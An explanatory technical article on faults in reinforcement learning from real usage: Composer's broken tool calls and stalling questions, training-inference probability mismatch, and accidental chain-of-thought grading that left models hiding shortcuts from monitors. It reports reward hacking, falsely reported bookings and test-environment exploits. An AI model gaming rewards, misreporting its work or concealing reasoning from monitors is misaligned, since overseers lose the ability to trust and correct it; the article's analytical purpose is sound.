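The invalid calls contribute nothing to this sum, so deleting an example in this kind of training has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0. At p = 20%, average updates of this size would raise the share of invalid calls from 10% to 50% in about 23 steps. Starting from 1%, reaching 50% would take about 180 steps. The habit would spread slowly at first and then faster, because the factor v(1 − v) is small when one action is rare.

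When the model has more than two possible actions, the probability lost by a failed attempt goes to all the alternatives. But the model also tries the valid alternatives, and training penalises them when they fail. Only invalid calls never lose probability through their own failures.

The model can learn this behavior without knowing about the filter. It only has to pick up signs that a task is hard, because the reward calculation is the same whether or not it knows why some of its actions go unpunished. Jackson and colleagues, however, write that Composer "figured out" the trick and broke its calls deliberately.

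The threshold of one half also depends on how engineers reduce noise. Before updating the weights, they usually subtract an average reward from each score. In a simulation, they can average several attempts at the same task. With one attempt per request, they may have to average over many different tasks. If 80% of all attempts succeed, that average is 0.6, and discarding an example has the same effect as giving it that average score. Training then favours an invalid call on any task with less than an 80% chance of success. Cassano declined to describe Composer's reward in the interview, so outsiders can't tell which threshold applied.

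The table shows the average push on z, leaving out the factor v(1 − v). A negative number means training makes invalid calls more common.

| Chance of success | Invalid calls discarded | Discarded, with an average of 0.6 subtracted | Invalid calls scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.6 | −1.2 | +0.4 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.6 | +1.0 |
| 80% | +0.6 | 0 | +1.6 |

The last column corresponds to Cursor's fix, which was to keep the invalid calls as negative examples. The push is then 2p whatever average the engineers subtract, so it is positive on any task the model has some chance of completing.

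Cursor's explanation is credible because its engineers had full access to the data and the mechanism follows from the mathematics. But Cursor published no figures on how common the invalid calls became or how long they continued, so outsiders can't judge how serious the fault was.

A similar effect may occur when engineers discard attempts that run too long. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites an earlier study in which this made a model's outputs lengthen too quickly. One would expect this if running over the limit let the model avoid a penalty. In small trials, Cursor saw no benefit from discarding long attempts, and kept them.

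Scoring invalid calls as failures works less well in long sessions. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it gets a single reward at the end, so one bad call hardly affects the score. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how engineers trained a later version with an added correction at the point of the mistake. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, they insert a hint there listing the available tools and record how it changes the model's probabilities. They then train the model, without the hint, to match those probabilities for that one step.

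### Questions instead of edits

The second fault involved a valid action, asking the user a clarifying question. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking these questions.

Tab's reward has the same structure, with a score of zero for making no suggestion, and it works as intended there. Asking a question can also be the right choice when a request is ambiguous. But Jackson and colleagues report that, because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a correction, the share of responses that included an edit would have fallen steeply.

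They don't describe the quirk, but having no penalty for questions could produce this result. Suppose a request is clear and an edit has a 90% chance of success, or 92% if the user first answers a question. Asking first raises the expected score from 0.80 to 0.84, so the model asks. The same comparison applies on the next turn, and the model may ask again. If each question lowered the score by 0.1, the model would edit straight away. It would still ask about a vague request where the answer raised the chance of success from 50% to 85%, because that would raise the expected score by 0.7 before the penalty.

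Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward to stabilise that rate. Like a count of the word "goblin", the edit rate measures behaviour directly and doesn't depend on the reward. The quality measures might not have shown the change, or might even have improved. Suppose users make 100 requests and the agent makes one edit for each. If 90% of its edits stay in the code on 70 easy requests and 40% do on 30 hard ones, 75 of the 100 edits last. If the agent asks questions instead of attempting the hard requests, only 63 edits last, but they are 90% of the edits it makes.

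Frequent releases can also hide a gradual decline. If each checkpoint makes 0.5% fewer edits than the one before, a comparison with the previous version will barely show it. After 30 checkpoints, which takes just over six days at the fastest release rate, the agent makes 14% fewer edits. A comparison with a fixed older version would reveal the decline.

However, a falling edit rate isn't always bad. In a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Building Cursor Composer*, Lee Robinson of Cursor said that early checkpoints of the first Composer made too many edits, and that the model later learned to search and read before editing. An engineer who remembered this could easily have mistaken the start of the second fault for progress. Cursor had separate tests for both sides of the problem in Composer 2. One measures whether the model edits code when the user has only asked a question, and another measures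 how it handles ambiguous requests.

### Whether users catch the cheating

Both faults are examples of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. The model can exploit every part of the software that collects and scores the data. But while a model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score, real users want their work done and will object, so each attempt at cheating works as a "bug report" for the training system.

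Cursor's two cases only partly support this. People whose tasks ended in a broken tool call had good reason to be unhappy, but the filter removed those examples, so their reactions had no effect on the model. In the second case, a user who gets a polite question may not object. The engineers found that fault by counting edits, but they don't say how they found the first.

The argument holds only if users notice a bad result and the software records their reaction against the right piece of work. Suppose the model can either make an honest attempt, which succeeds with probability p, or take a shortcut that looks finished but has a hidden flaw. The shortcut scores −1 if a complaint about the flaw reaches the reward, which happens with probability d, and +1 otherwise. Its average score is 1 − 2d, compared with 2p − 1 for the honest attempt, so the shortcut pays whenever

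d < 1 − p

With p = 70%, training favours the honest attempt only if more than 30% of the flaws reach the reward. If users notice 60% of the flaws and the software links 60% of the complaints to the right session, d is 36%, which is enough. If a redesign then opens a new conversation for each follow-up message, and the software can link only 40% of complaints, d falls to 24%. Training would then favour the shortcut, and the people who redesigned the window would have no reason to expect it.

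Composer gets its feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security hole or a rare crash may not appear for months. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to report bookings it hadn't made when users couldn't see the result. Cursor expects agents to work for hours between messages, which should give it fewer but clearer reactions, because users will judge finished work. The loop would then have to slow down, and a fault would take longer to show up in the data.

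Engineers can also catch cheating in simulations. To create tasks for Composer 2.5, Cursor deleted features from working programs and asked the model to rebuild them. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found both tricks with monitoring tools that use AI agents, and no user was involved. One clear advantage of real use is that the model can't mistake it for a test. Cassano said Composer could sometimes tell when it was in an artificial environment and would then try tricks to raise its reward.

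### Changing the harness under a trained model

A model trained with one set of tools learns their details. Cassano said that Composer could use its tools well even without its prompt, because training had built the best way of using each one into the weights. Robinson said that access to Cursor's semantic search, which finds code by meaning instead of exact wording, improved Composer's score on questions about a codebase by 23.5%. Most other models also improved, but Composer's gain was particularly large, which he attributed to its training with the same search tool.

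The harness is therefore part of what the model has learned, and an ordinary edit to it can cause trouble in two stages. Suppose an engineer renames an argument of the search tool from "query" to "pattern" and updates the description in the prompt. A general-purpose model would probably follow the new description. Composer, trained with the old name, might keep using it, and its searches would fail until it learned the new one.

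The second stage depends on how the pipeline scores those failures. The old filter would drop the failed searches from the data, so the model would learn nothing from them directly. The corrected rule would count each one against the model, which might then learn the new name or might learn to avoid the search tool and use the terminal instead. If its use of search fell from 50% of sessions to 1%, restoring the old name would not quickly reverse the drop, because only one session in a hundred would provide evidence that search worked again.

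This example is hypothetical, but the *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a similar collapse. During training, the model sometimes began using only the terminal, and it also wrote long chains of reasoning into code comments. The engineers watched for such habits and added rewards to counter them. The report doesn't say what caused the habits.

Cursor tries to keep the harness the same in training and in use. It runs a shadow copy of the product's servers for training, so that simulated sessions use the real tools. It also fixes the server and editor versions for each evaluation, so that the effect of a harness edit isn't mistaken for a change in the model. But some differences are deliberate. In training, the tools may check their arguments more strictly than in the product, which teaches the model to be precise. An engineer who made the two versions identical to tidy up the code would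 remove that part of the training.

The boundary between model and harness is also becoming less clear. When a long session fills the model's memory, many products have the harness shorten the history. Composer instead writes its own summaries, and the session's final reward applies to them too, so the model learns both to write summaries and to work from them. A new rule for when to summarise would affect both skills.

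*Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Cognition, the company behind the code editor Windsurf, that looks for bugs in a programmer's latest changes. Staff who tried an early version complained that it reported bugs it could have ruled out by looking up a variable's definition, but the model had no efficient tool for doing so. The engineers added lookup tools to both Windsurf and the training environment, then retrained the model.

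They also used the trials to set a penalty for slowness. They measured how long staff waited before switching to something else, and based the penalty on the share who would have switched by the time an answer arrived. If 30% had switched within ten seconds, a ten-second answer would get a penalty of about 0.3. SWE-check had this training before release, not in production, but the penalty still depends on the interface staff used in the trials. If a later design let people keep working while the check ran, they might switch away at once without minding the delay, and the same measurement would produce a much harsher penalty.

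Cursor's usage data now also shapes more general models. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026. Cursor says Grok 4.5, which it trained jointly with SpaceXAI, learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including exchanges between developers and agents. Unlike Composer, Grok 4.5 also trained on research papers and other knowledge work. A flaw in how the editor recorded those exchanges could therefore affect a model that people use for much more than coding.

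SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build in late November. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that Cursor's harness now also runs the company's terminal tool, which supports models from Anthropic, Google and others. An engineer who adjusts a tool in the harness to suit one model may therefore change it for all of them, including any that learned to use the earlier version.

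## Training software faults: mismatched probabilities and a misapplied penalty

Cursor's two faults were in the code that turned users' reactions into rewards. Reinforcement learning also depends on software further from the product: the programs that generate the model's text and update its weights, and the code that passes its work to a grader. Most of the evidence about faults in this software comes from training runs rather than production loops, but it still matters for production because a model that learns from its users needs the same components. Composer's training, for example, relies on on-policy data, and a mismatch between the program that generates text and the one that updates weights can make such data off-policy without anyone noticing.

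### One model, two sets of probabilities

A language model writes by repeatedly picking a token from a list of probabilities. Training later needs the probability of each chosen token again to calculate how to adjust the weights. Most teams generate text with a fast inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute the updates with a separate trainer, such as FSDP or Megatron. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two programs give the same token slightly different probabilities, even though they load the same weights, because they differ in their low-level code, the order in which they add numbers and their numerical precision.

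The order of additions matters because computers round. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding loses the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model does billions of additions for every token. Most of the resulting errors are tiny, but Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found tokens to which vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP a probability of 0. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports the same pattern, with a small average difference, a few extreme tokens, and places where the two programs give the highest probability to different tokens.

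Small differences can also add up, because the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the trainer's figure is 0.1% too high for every token, then over 2,000 tokens the error grows to

1.001²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 7.4

and the trainer treats the response as more than seven times as likely as it really was. Real errors go in both directions and partly cancel. If each error were 0.1% up or down at random, the total would typically be about 0.1% × √2000, or 4.5%. The mismatch is therefore most dangerous when something pushes many of the errors the same way.

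### Why the mismatch biases training

Suppose a model chooses between two equally good tokens, A and B, and either one earns a reward of 1. The trainer gives A a probability of p = 0.9. With the same policy gradient rule as in the example of Composer's invalid calls, choosing A raises A's score by 1 − p = 0.1, and choosing B lowers it by p = 0.9. If the engine also picks A 90% of the time, the average change is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, which is right, since neither token is better. But if the engine picks A only 80% of the time (q = 0.8), the average change is

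0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.1

and training makes A less likely although A is as good as B. If both tokens earned −1 instead, the change would be +0.1, which would move the trainer further away from the engine's probabilities.

*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) calls this push the drift. Engineers usually subtract the average reward for a task, but this doesn't remove the drift. The expected reward is above that average partway through a good answer and below it after a mistake, so the drift acts exactly where the model has something to learn.

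The standard correction is importance sampling, which weights each token by the ratio of the two probabilities:

r = p/q = trainer's probability / engine's probability

In the example, A gets a weight of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 and B a weight of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The average change becomes 0.8 × 1.125 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0, as it should be.

The ratio can become extreme. A token with a probability of 0.001 in the engine and 0.5 in the trainer would count 500 times, and one such token could dominate an update. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed truncated importance sampling, which caps the weight at a limit C:

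weight = min(p/q, C)

Several open-source training frameworks, including VeRL and OpenRLHF, soon adopted it. But the cap brings back some of the bias. Suppose the engine picks B 2% of the time, but the trainer computes its probability as 10%. The exact weight for B is 5, but a cap of 2 lowers it to 2. The average change is then +0.054, compared with +0.08 without correction and 0 with exact weights.

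Weighting single tokens also corrects only the probability of each token given the text before it, not the probability that the engine would have produced that text. In the 2,000-token example, every token gets a weight close to 1, even though the probability of the whole response is off by a factor of 7.4. Weighting whole responses would fix this, but the weights would vary so much that a few responses could outweigh all the rest.

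### Routine changes that widen the gap

An engine's output depends on how busy it is. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to add the numbers depends on the batch's size. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which a large Qwen model received the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times. The model always chose the most likely token, so every answer should have been the same, but it produced 80 different ones. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". In a production loop, the batch size would vary with traffic, so a new feature that made the servers busier could slightly change the probabilities behind the training data.

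Upgrades can have a similar effect. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the same calculation may give a different result on a different graphics processor or with a different version of the software library PyTorch. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the processors noticeably changed the responses. The problem was worst in models that reason at length, because a small rounding difference in an early token can change all the reasoning that follows. Upgrading only the inference engine changes q but not p.

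Lowering precision is a more deliberate change. Storing weights as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones halves the memory they need and can make a service cheaper to run, but it also rounds every weight more coarsely. If the trainer keeps the 16-bit weights, it and the serving program are in effect running slightly different models.

A mismatch can arise if the software saves a response as text and converts it back into tokens for training, because the same text can often be split in more than one way. Suppose the model generated "unhappy" as "un" and "happy", but the conversion splits it into "unh" and "appy". The trainer then computes probabilities for two tokens the model never generated, and the first might be extremely unlikely. Li and colleagues recommend passing the original token numbers to the trainer. A developer who simplified a product's logs by storing only the text would introduce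 this fault without changing the model.

A sampling setting can hide the mismatch. Many products use top-p sampling, which drops the least likely tokens and scales up the probabilities of the rest. If the remaining tokens had a combined probability of 0.9, a token at 0.45 rises to 0.5. If the engine reports the original 0.45, the ratio appears to be exactly 1, but it is actually 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. Yao and colleagues found that the version of vLLM they used could not directly return the adjusted probabilities, so they patched it.

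All these faults resemble training-serving skew, but rebuilding the inputs afterwards, as Yandex does, isn't enough to correct them. A company that trains on conversations can't go back and change the engine that produced them, because users have already read and reacted to the replies. It has to record each reply's tokens and their true probabilities as it serves the reply.

### What the experiments found

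Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems in three ways. Without correction, the reward collapsed partway through, with a sharp spike in the loss around step 318. Training went smoothly with importance weighting, and also when engineers removed the mismatch by rewriting both programs so that their results agreed to the last bit.

Li and colleagues compared the corrections under different kinds of mismatch. They trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, for 40 steps on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. In one condition, the engine used 8-bit numbers. In another, it kept its starting weights while the trainer updated its own. This exaggerates a common way to save time, in which the engine fetches new weights only occasionally. The table shows the share of test puzzles solved, which was 8.2% before training and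 46.5% after training without a mismatch.

| Correction | 8-bit engine | Engine with old weights | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% | 27.1% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Both corrections | 46.0% | 32.0% | 30.5% |

Score centering calculates the drift at each point and subtracts it, so in the two-token example it would cancel the −0.1. It worked perfectly for the 8-bit engine and poorly for the engine with old weights. The test used only 64 puzzles, so differences of a few percentage points mean little, but the gap between 46.5% and 12.2% is too large to be chance.

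The researchers explain it by how each mismatch develops. Rounding errors stay about the same size throughout training, so one fixed kind of correction is enough. Old weights create a feedback loop. A biased update moves the trainer further from the engine, the larger gap makes the next update more biased, and so on. Importance sampling interrupts this loop only while the ratios stay fairly even. A standard way to check is the effective sample size,

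(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

If 90 tokens have a weight of 0.5 and ten have a weight of 5, the 100 tokens carry only as much information as 33 equally weighted ones, so their effective sample size is 33. On a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, importance sampling stopped keeping training stable at step 11, when the effective sample size fell below half the actual sample size. The researchers' own method loads new model weights into the engine at that point, which prevented the collapse.

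The interval between weight updates can determine whether training works, even though it looks like a setting for network traffic. An engineer who lengthened it to save bandwidth might see no problem for ten steps. In the experiments in *Beyond Precision* (2026), corrections sometimes only delayed a collapse. The paper recommends adjusting the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, during training.

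Removing the mismatch at its source slows generation. On one processor, generating 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM and 42 seconds with Thinking Machines Lab's best version that gave identical results regardless of batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar feature for another engine, SGLang. A 60% longer wait may be acceptable in a training run, but a company with paying users would probably correct for the mismatch instead, which requires logs that contain the right probabilities.

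These experiments show that a mismatch can ruin a training run and that an engine's settings can cause such a mismatch. The claim that a routine upgrade in a live product can lead to a worse model is an inference, though the mathematics is the same for experiments and live products.

### A penalty on the model's written reasoning

A fault in the grading code can be harder to detect because the results may look better. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers check this text for signs of cheating. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, reported that GPT-4o could detect cheating on coding tasks by o3-mini, a stronger model, by reading its reasoning. This could work far better than monitoring only o3-mini's actions and outputs.

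The OpenAI researchers found that penalising a model for mentioning cheating in its reasoning helped if the training pressure was light. Under stronger pressure, a model could learn to hide its intentions and keep cheating. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's resulting advice that developers not put strong pressure on the reasoning of their most advanced models.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng,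 2026), signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common during the run, which was small and did not contribute to any production model.

This could be mistaken for progress. For example, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts per 1,000 tasks at the start, and that the 26% rise in signs of shortcuts means 26% more shortcuts.

| Per 1,000 tasks | Start of training | End of training |
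|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A team that counted suspicious words would report a fall of 61%. A team that counted openly acknowledged shortcuts would report a fall of 10%. Only a team that examined the solutions would find that shortcuts had increased, and that the hidden ones had quadrupled. (Words may have fallen further than acknowledged shortcuts because the model wrote less about each one.)

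The penalty failed because it lowered the reward only for shortcuts the model admitted. Suppose a successful shortcut earns 1, an honest attempt succeeds 60% of the time and so earns 0.6 on average, and the penalty for admitting a shortcut is 0.5. An admitted shortcut then earns 0.5, less than an honest attempt, but one the model doesn't admit still earns 1, however large the penalty.

Even a mild penalty could produce the change Google saw. The odds that the model took a shortcut silently rather than openly rose by a factor of about 4.5. Under the formula from the GPT-4o example, e^(lead/β) with β = 0.1, an average advantage of 0.15 for not mentioning the shortcut is enough to produce that increase.

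Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. The model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in the first one. However, both runs were small, and the solutions were classified by characteristics that are associated with shortcuts but may not always indicate one.

### Similar errors at Anthropic and OpenAI

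Anthropic disclosed a related fault in April 2026, in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error gave reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which score responses by how good they seem. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

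Anthropic says it does not know whether the error significantly affected how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. In one reassuring test, the model did just as well on mathematics problems when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it was not hiding useful information in the exact wording. The test would not detect a model that left things out of its written reasoning.

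*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critical post, points out that a separate error had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning, in fewer than one in 10,000 samples. It suggests that many groups may have been building training tasks in parallel, with nobody responsible for checking all of them. It also argues that the larger fault would have been easy to find. An engineer could have read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received. With 8% of episodes affected, the chance of missing all of them is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have missed the smaller fault about 99% of the time. An automatic test could catch both faults by changing only the reasoning in a saved episode and checking whether the score changes.

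Readers of the post disagreed about the harm. One argued that reward code for an office task checks whether the task is done, so the reasoning would not have affected the score. Another replied that a preference model would naturally mark down a stated intention to cheat, even if its instructions covered only the result. The extent of the harm depends on how many of the affected episodes used a preference model, and Anthropic says only that some did.

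In May 2026 OpenAI reported that it too had accidentally graded reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini versions. GPT-5.5 was not affected. The company found no clear reduction in how well monitors could read the models' reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept its policy of trying not to grade reasoning. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI also built an automatic system to detect such grading and used it to search earlier runs. The outside reviewer thought OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

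OpenAI's and Google's results are compatible because a penalty has a much smaller effect when it applies in few episodes. Suppose the 0.15 advantage for leaving a shortcut unreported applied in only 8% of episodes, and the model behaved the same way in every episode. The average advantage would be 0.012, and the share of shortcuts left unreported would rise from 11.2% to about 12.4%. Researchers would need roughly 10,000 shortcuts from each version of the model to detect that increase reliably. But if the model could distinguish the affected tasks from others, it might learn to leave shortcuts unreported only in those tasks, and a general test would probably miss the change.

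According to a comment on the critical post, the fault affected 7.8% of episodes for a later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, and far fewer for Opus 4.8. The comment also says that this reduction made no significant difference to tests of stealth or of how easily monitors could follow the reasoning. This is weak evidence that the fault had little effect, because the two models also differ in other ways.

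A production loop could put the same pressure on reasoning even with no error in the reward code. Suppose a coding product trains its model on users' ratings, and its designers add a panel showing the model's reasoning to make the model easier to check. Some users read "I'll skip the failing test for now" and click thumbs-down, while users who get the same shortcut without the remark don't notice it and click thumbs-up. These ratings would train the next version to leave such remarks out.

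## Managing changes to systems that learn after deployment

An engineer who adds a panel showing a model's reasoning has no obvious reason to consult the team that trains the model. The panel's tests will also pass, because they run on the current weights. Companies therefore need checks at several points in the learning loop. Each check takes time, uses computing power or makes the product somewhat worse.

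### Before the change

Engineers first need to know which models read the data their software produces. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to practice at Google, Zinkevich advises teams to know who maintains each input and to document where it comes from. McGlohon recommends telling data owners where and when each model needs their data, and agreeing on whom to call when something breaks.

A voluntary register of the systems that read a log misses any that nobody declares. A company can find these by requiring permission to read the log, though this slows down every team that wants data. Once the register is complete, code-review software can automatically request approval from a model's owners for edits to event definitions, filters, prompts and any button that produces labels.

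Reviewers can still miss the effect of an edit. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, limiting final responses to 100 words and the text between tool calls to 25 words. According to InfoQ (2026), weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop in quality for two models. Anthropic says the instruction caused harm when combined with other prompt changes, and withdrew it after four days. In a product that trained on its own conversations, the overly terse replies from those days would also have entered the training data.

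*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) suggests a stricter test for refactoring, which is to train one model with the old feature code and another with the new code, on the same data, and check that the two models are identical. This works only if training is deterministic, which it often isn't for neural networks. A test that takes less compute is to run both versions of the code on the same recorded requests and compare the feature values. That could have revealed Google's stuck feature, but only if the replay recreated the condition that produced the −1s. If the cause was a failed request to another live system, a replay with stored responses would have missed it.

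### Logging what the model saw

Suppose a model ranks a post when it has three comments, and the training job looks up the comment count a day later and finds 300. The model then learns from people's responses to a post with three comments as if the post had 300. Zinkevich recommends saving the features at serving time and training on the saved values. YouTube switched its home page to this method, which significantly improved quality and simplified the code. Teams that can't store every example can save a small fraction to check that training and serving use the same values. If the features come from a table that changes slowly, copying the table hourly or daily removes most of the mismatch.

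This method doesn't protect against errors in serving. Google's stuck feature had the same wrong value in serving and in training, so the two matched. Recording the software version with each example helps in such cases. In the illustration of Facebook's late clicks, the average click rate fell slowly as phones updated, but a chart split by app version would have shown 2% for the old version and 1.4% for the new one from the first day.

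A system that chooses between actions should also record how likely it was to choose each one. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that picks articles for the MSN home page. To explore, the service sometimes picks at random. For each visit, it logs the situation, the article, the probability p of choosing that article, and the reward r, which is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Engineers can then estimate from N logged visits how a different policy, or rule for choosing, would have performed:

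estimated reward = (1/N) × sum of r/p over the visits where the new policy would have chosen the logged article

As with the correction for an item's position on the page, clicks on rarely shown articles count for more.

The estimate depends on the logged probability p being correct, and ordinary software can easily make it wrong. MSN's editors sometimes lock a story in place. A typical logging system would then record the locked story with the probability of the article the model had picked. Suppose editors lock one story on 10% of visits and the model chooses among K articles. On a locked visit, the model had picked article i with probability p(i), so a click on the locked story gets a weight of 1/p(i). The average weight is the sum of p(i) × 1/p(i) over all articles, which is K, when it should be 1. The story's estimated click rate is therefore 0.9 + 0.1K times the true rate, or 2.9 times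 with 20 articles.

Agarwal and colleagues measured the effect of such faults by adding them to real MSN training data. They compared a policy's estimated performance in training with its performance on later, correct data. Without a fault, the two figures were within 5% of each other.

| Fault in the training data | Gap between training and test |
|---|---|
| Browsing history replaced by default values in 20% of examples | 1.2 times |
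| Clicks on two popular articles arrive before the rest | 1.3 times |
| User demographics missing | 2.4 times |
| Choice overridden in 10% of examples, with the old probability kept | 3.0 times |
| The chosen article included as an input | 8.7 times |

The last fault is the worst because the model learns to rely on information that doesn't exist until after it has chosen. Agarwal and colleagues had seen all but the second fault in practice. Their table shows how far each fault distorts the estimate, but not how many clicks a live site would lose.

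The logging added little computing load. The service increased MSN's processor time per request by 4.9%, and each decision took 0.2 milliseconds. Exploration required a larger commitment from MSN, which let the service choose at random a third of the time. Even so, in a two-week test, one prominent part of the page got over 25% more clicks than it did with the editors' own ordering.

The service also records which model made each decision, the starting point of the random number generator, and the order in which the learner processed events. Engineers can then rerun the whole learning process and find where it departs from the original. Reruns revealed dropped data in several cases. In another case, a rerun helped trace a poor MSN model to a bug in the learning software, which had reset the range of allowed predictions so that the range no longer matched the rewards.

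### Holding data back from training

A quarantine keeps new data out of training until it has passed automatic checks, such as comparisons with a schema, and people have had time to notice a problem. The model is therefore always slightly out of date. On MSN, a policy trained on one day's data got 73% as many clicks the next day as a policy trained on that day's data, and 46% as many the day after. The comparison may favour the newer policies, which had trained on data from the day of the test. News is an extreme case. Zinkevich says that leaving Google Play's search model without updates can do harm in under a month.

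Whether a quarantine is worthwhile depends on how often faults occur. Suppose a one-day delay reduces clicks by 1%, and that without it a site would have two faults a year, each reducing clicks by 20% for five days. Over a year, the site would lose 3.65 days' worth of clicks to the delay but only two days' worth to the faults, so the quarantine isn't worthwhile. If the delay reduces clicks by only 0.1%, the yearly loss falls to about 0.37 days' worth, and the quarantine is worthwhile provided it catches at least one fault every year.

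Logging the software version lets engineers separate the data by version. When a tenth of users have a new app version, the model can train on data from the other nine-tenths while engineers compare the two groups' data. The comparison is imperfect because people who update early may behave differently from the rest.

To deal with a stalled stream of clicks, Facebook's engineers proposed automatic disconnection, which stops training when the data suddenly change. The product keeps running on the last weights, but unprocessed data pile up. A trainer that processes data 25% faster than they arrive needs 32 hours to catch up after an eight-hour pause. McGlohon therefore recommends keeping spare capacity for recovery and deciding in advance which jobs go first. The trainer also shouldn't simply resume where it stopped, because the data that triggered the disconnection are at the front of the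 queue.

### Before release

Zinkevich recommends running the new model and the current one on the same queries and measuring how much their results differ. A large difference after a routine retraining needs an explanation. Engineers should also compare the model with itself, because a system that gives different results for identical queries makes any other comparison unreliable.

Testing each slice of the data separately can reveal damage that an average hides. Breck and colleagues give the example of overall accuracy rising by 1% while accuracy in one country falls by 50%, often because part of the training data was lost or late. They suggest two limits for each slice, such as an error rate below 5% and a change of less than 1% from the previous release. At an error rate of 5%, distinguishing a one-point change from chance takes about 3,800 separate labeled examples per slice for each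 model release. A team that tests 50 countries on five app versions has 250 slices and would need about 950,000 examples for each release.

Breck and colleagues recommend tight limits on changes from the previous version, to catch sudden declines, and looser limits on performance against a fixed set of validation data, to catch slow ones. The same approach applies to tests of behaviour, such as Cursor's edit rate or the sycophancy tests that OpenAI added in 2025.

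In a staged rollout, a new version first handles a small share of traffic, called a canary, and gets more if nothing goes wrong. This quickly catches mismatches between a model and the software that runs it. For example, a refactoring may replace an operation in the learning library with a faster one. Models trained afterwards use the new operation, so an older server can't load them.

Engineers can end a canary release of an ordinary program once the new version runs properly, but a change's effect on learning builds up over several model updates, as in the one-weight loop. If the canary gets 1% of traffic and its logs go into the shared training data, the effect is also about a hundred times smaller than it would be at full release. To see the full effect, engineers have to keep the canary running through several updates and train a separate model on its data, as in A/B tests with separate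 logs.

Zinkevich describes a system that would pass a short test and fail later. It scores each app only on that app's own history with a given search. At first its results are nearly identical to the current system's, but it never shows a new app because new apps have no history. He says the only way to see how such a system behaves in the long run is to train it only on data collected while it was live, which he calls "very difficult".

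A holdout gives the next model data that the current one hasn't influenced. Suppose a spam filter blocks 75% of spam. If the team exempts 1% of all messages from the filter, users see 25.75% of the spam instead of 25%, an increase of 3%. If the next version trains only on the exempt messages, the current filter's decisions don't affect what it learns, which corresponds to k = 0 in the one-weight loop.

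The better the filter, the more the holdout increases spam in percentage terms. For a filter that blocks 95% of spam, the same 1% exemption lets through 19% more, and for one that blocks 99%, it nearly doubles the spam users see. Zinkevich suggests an even smaller sample for filters this good, since 10,000 examples are enough to measure accuracy, though they may be too few for training.

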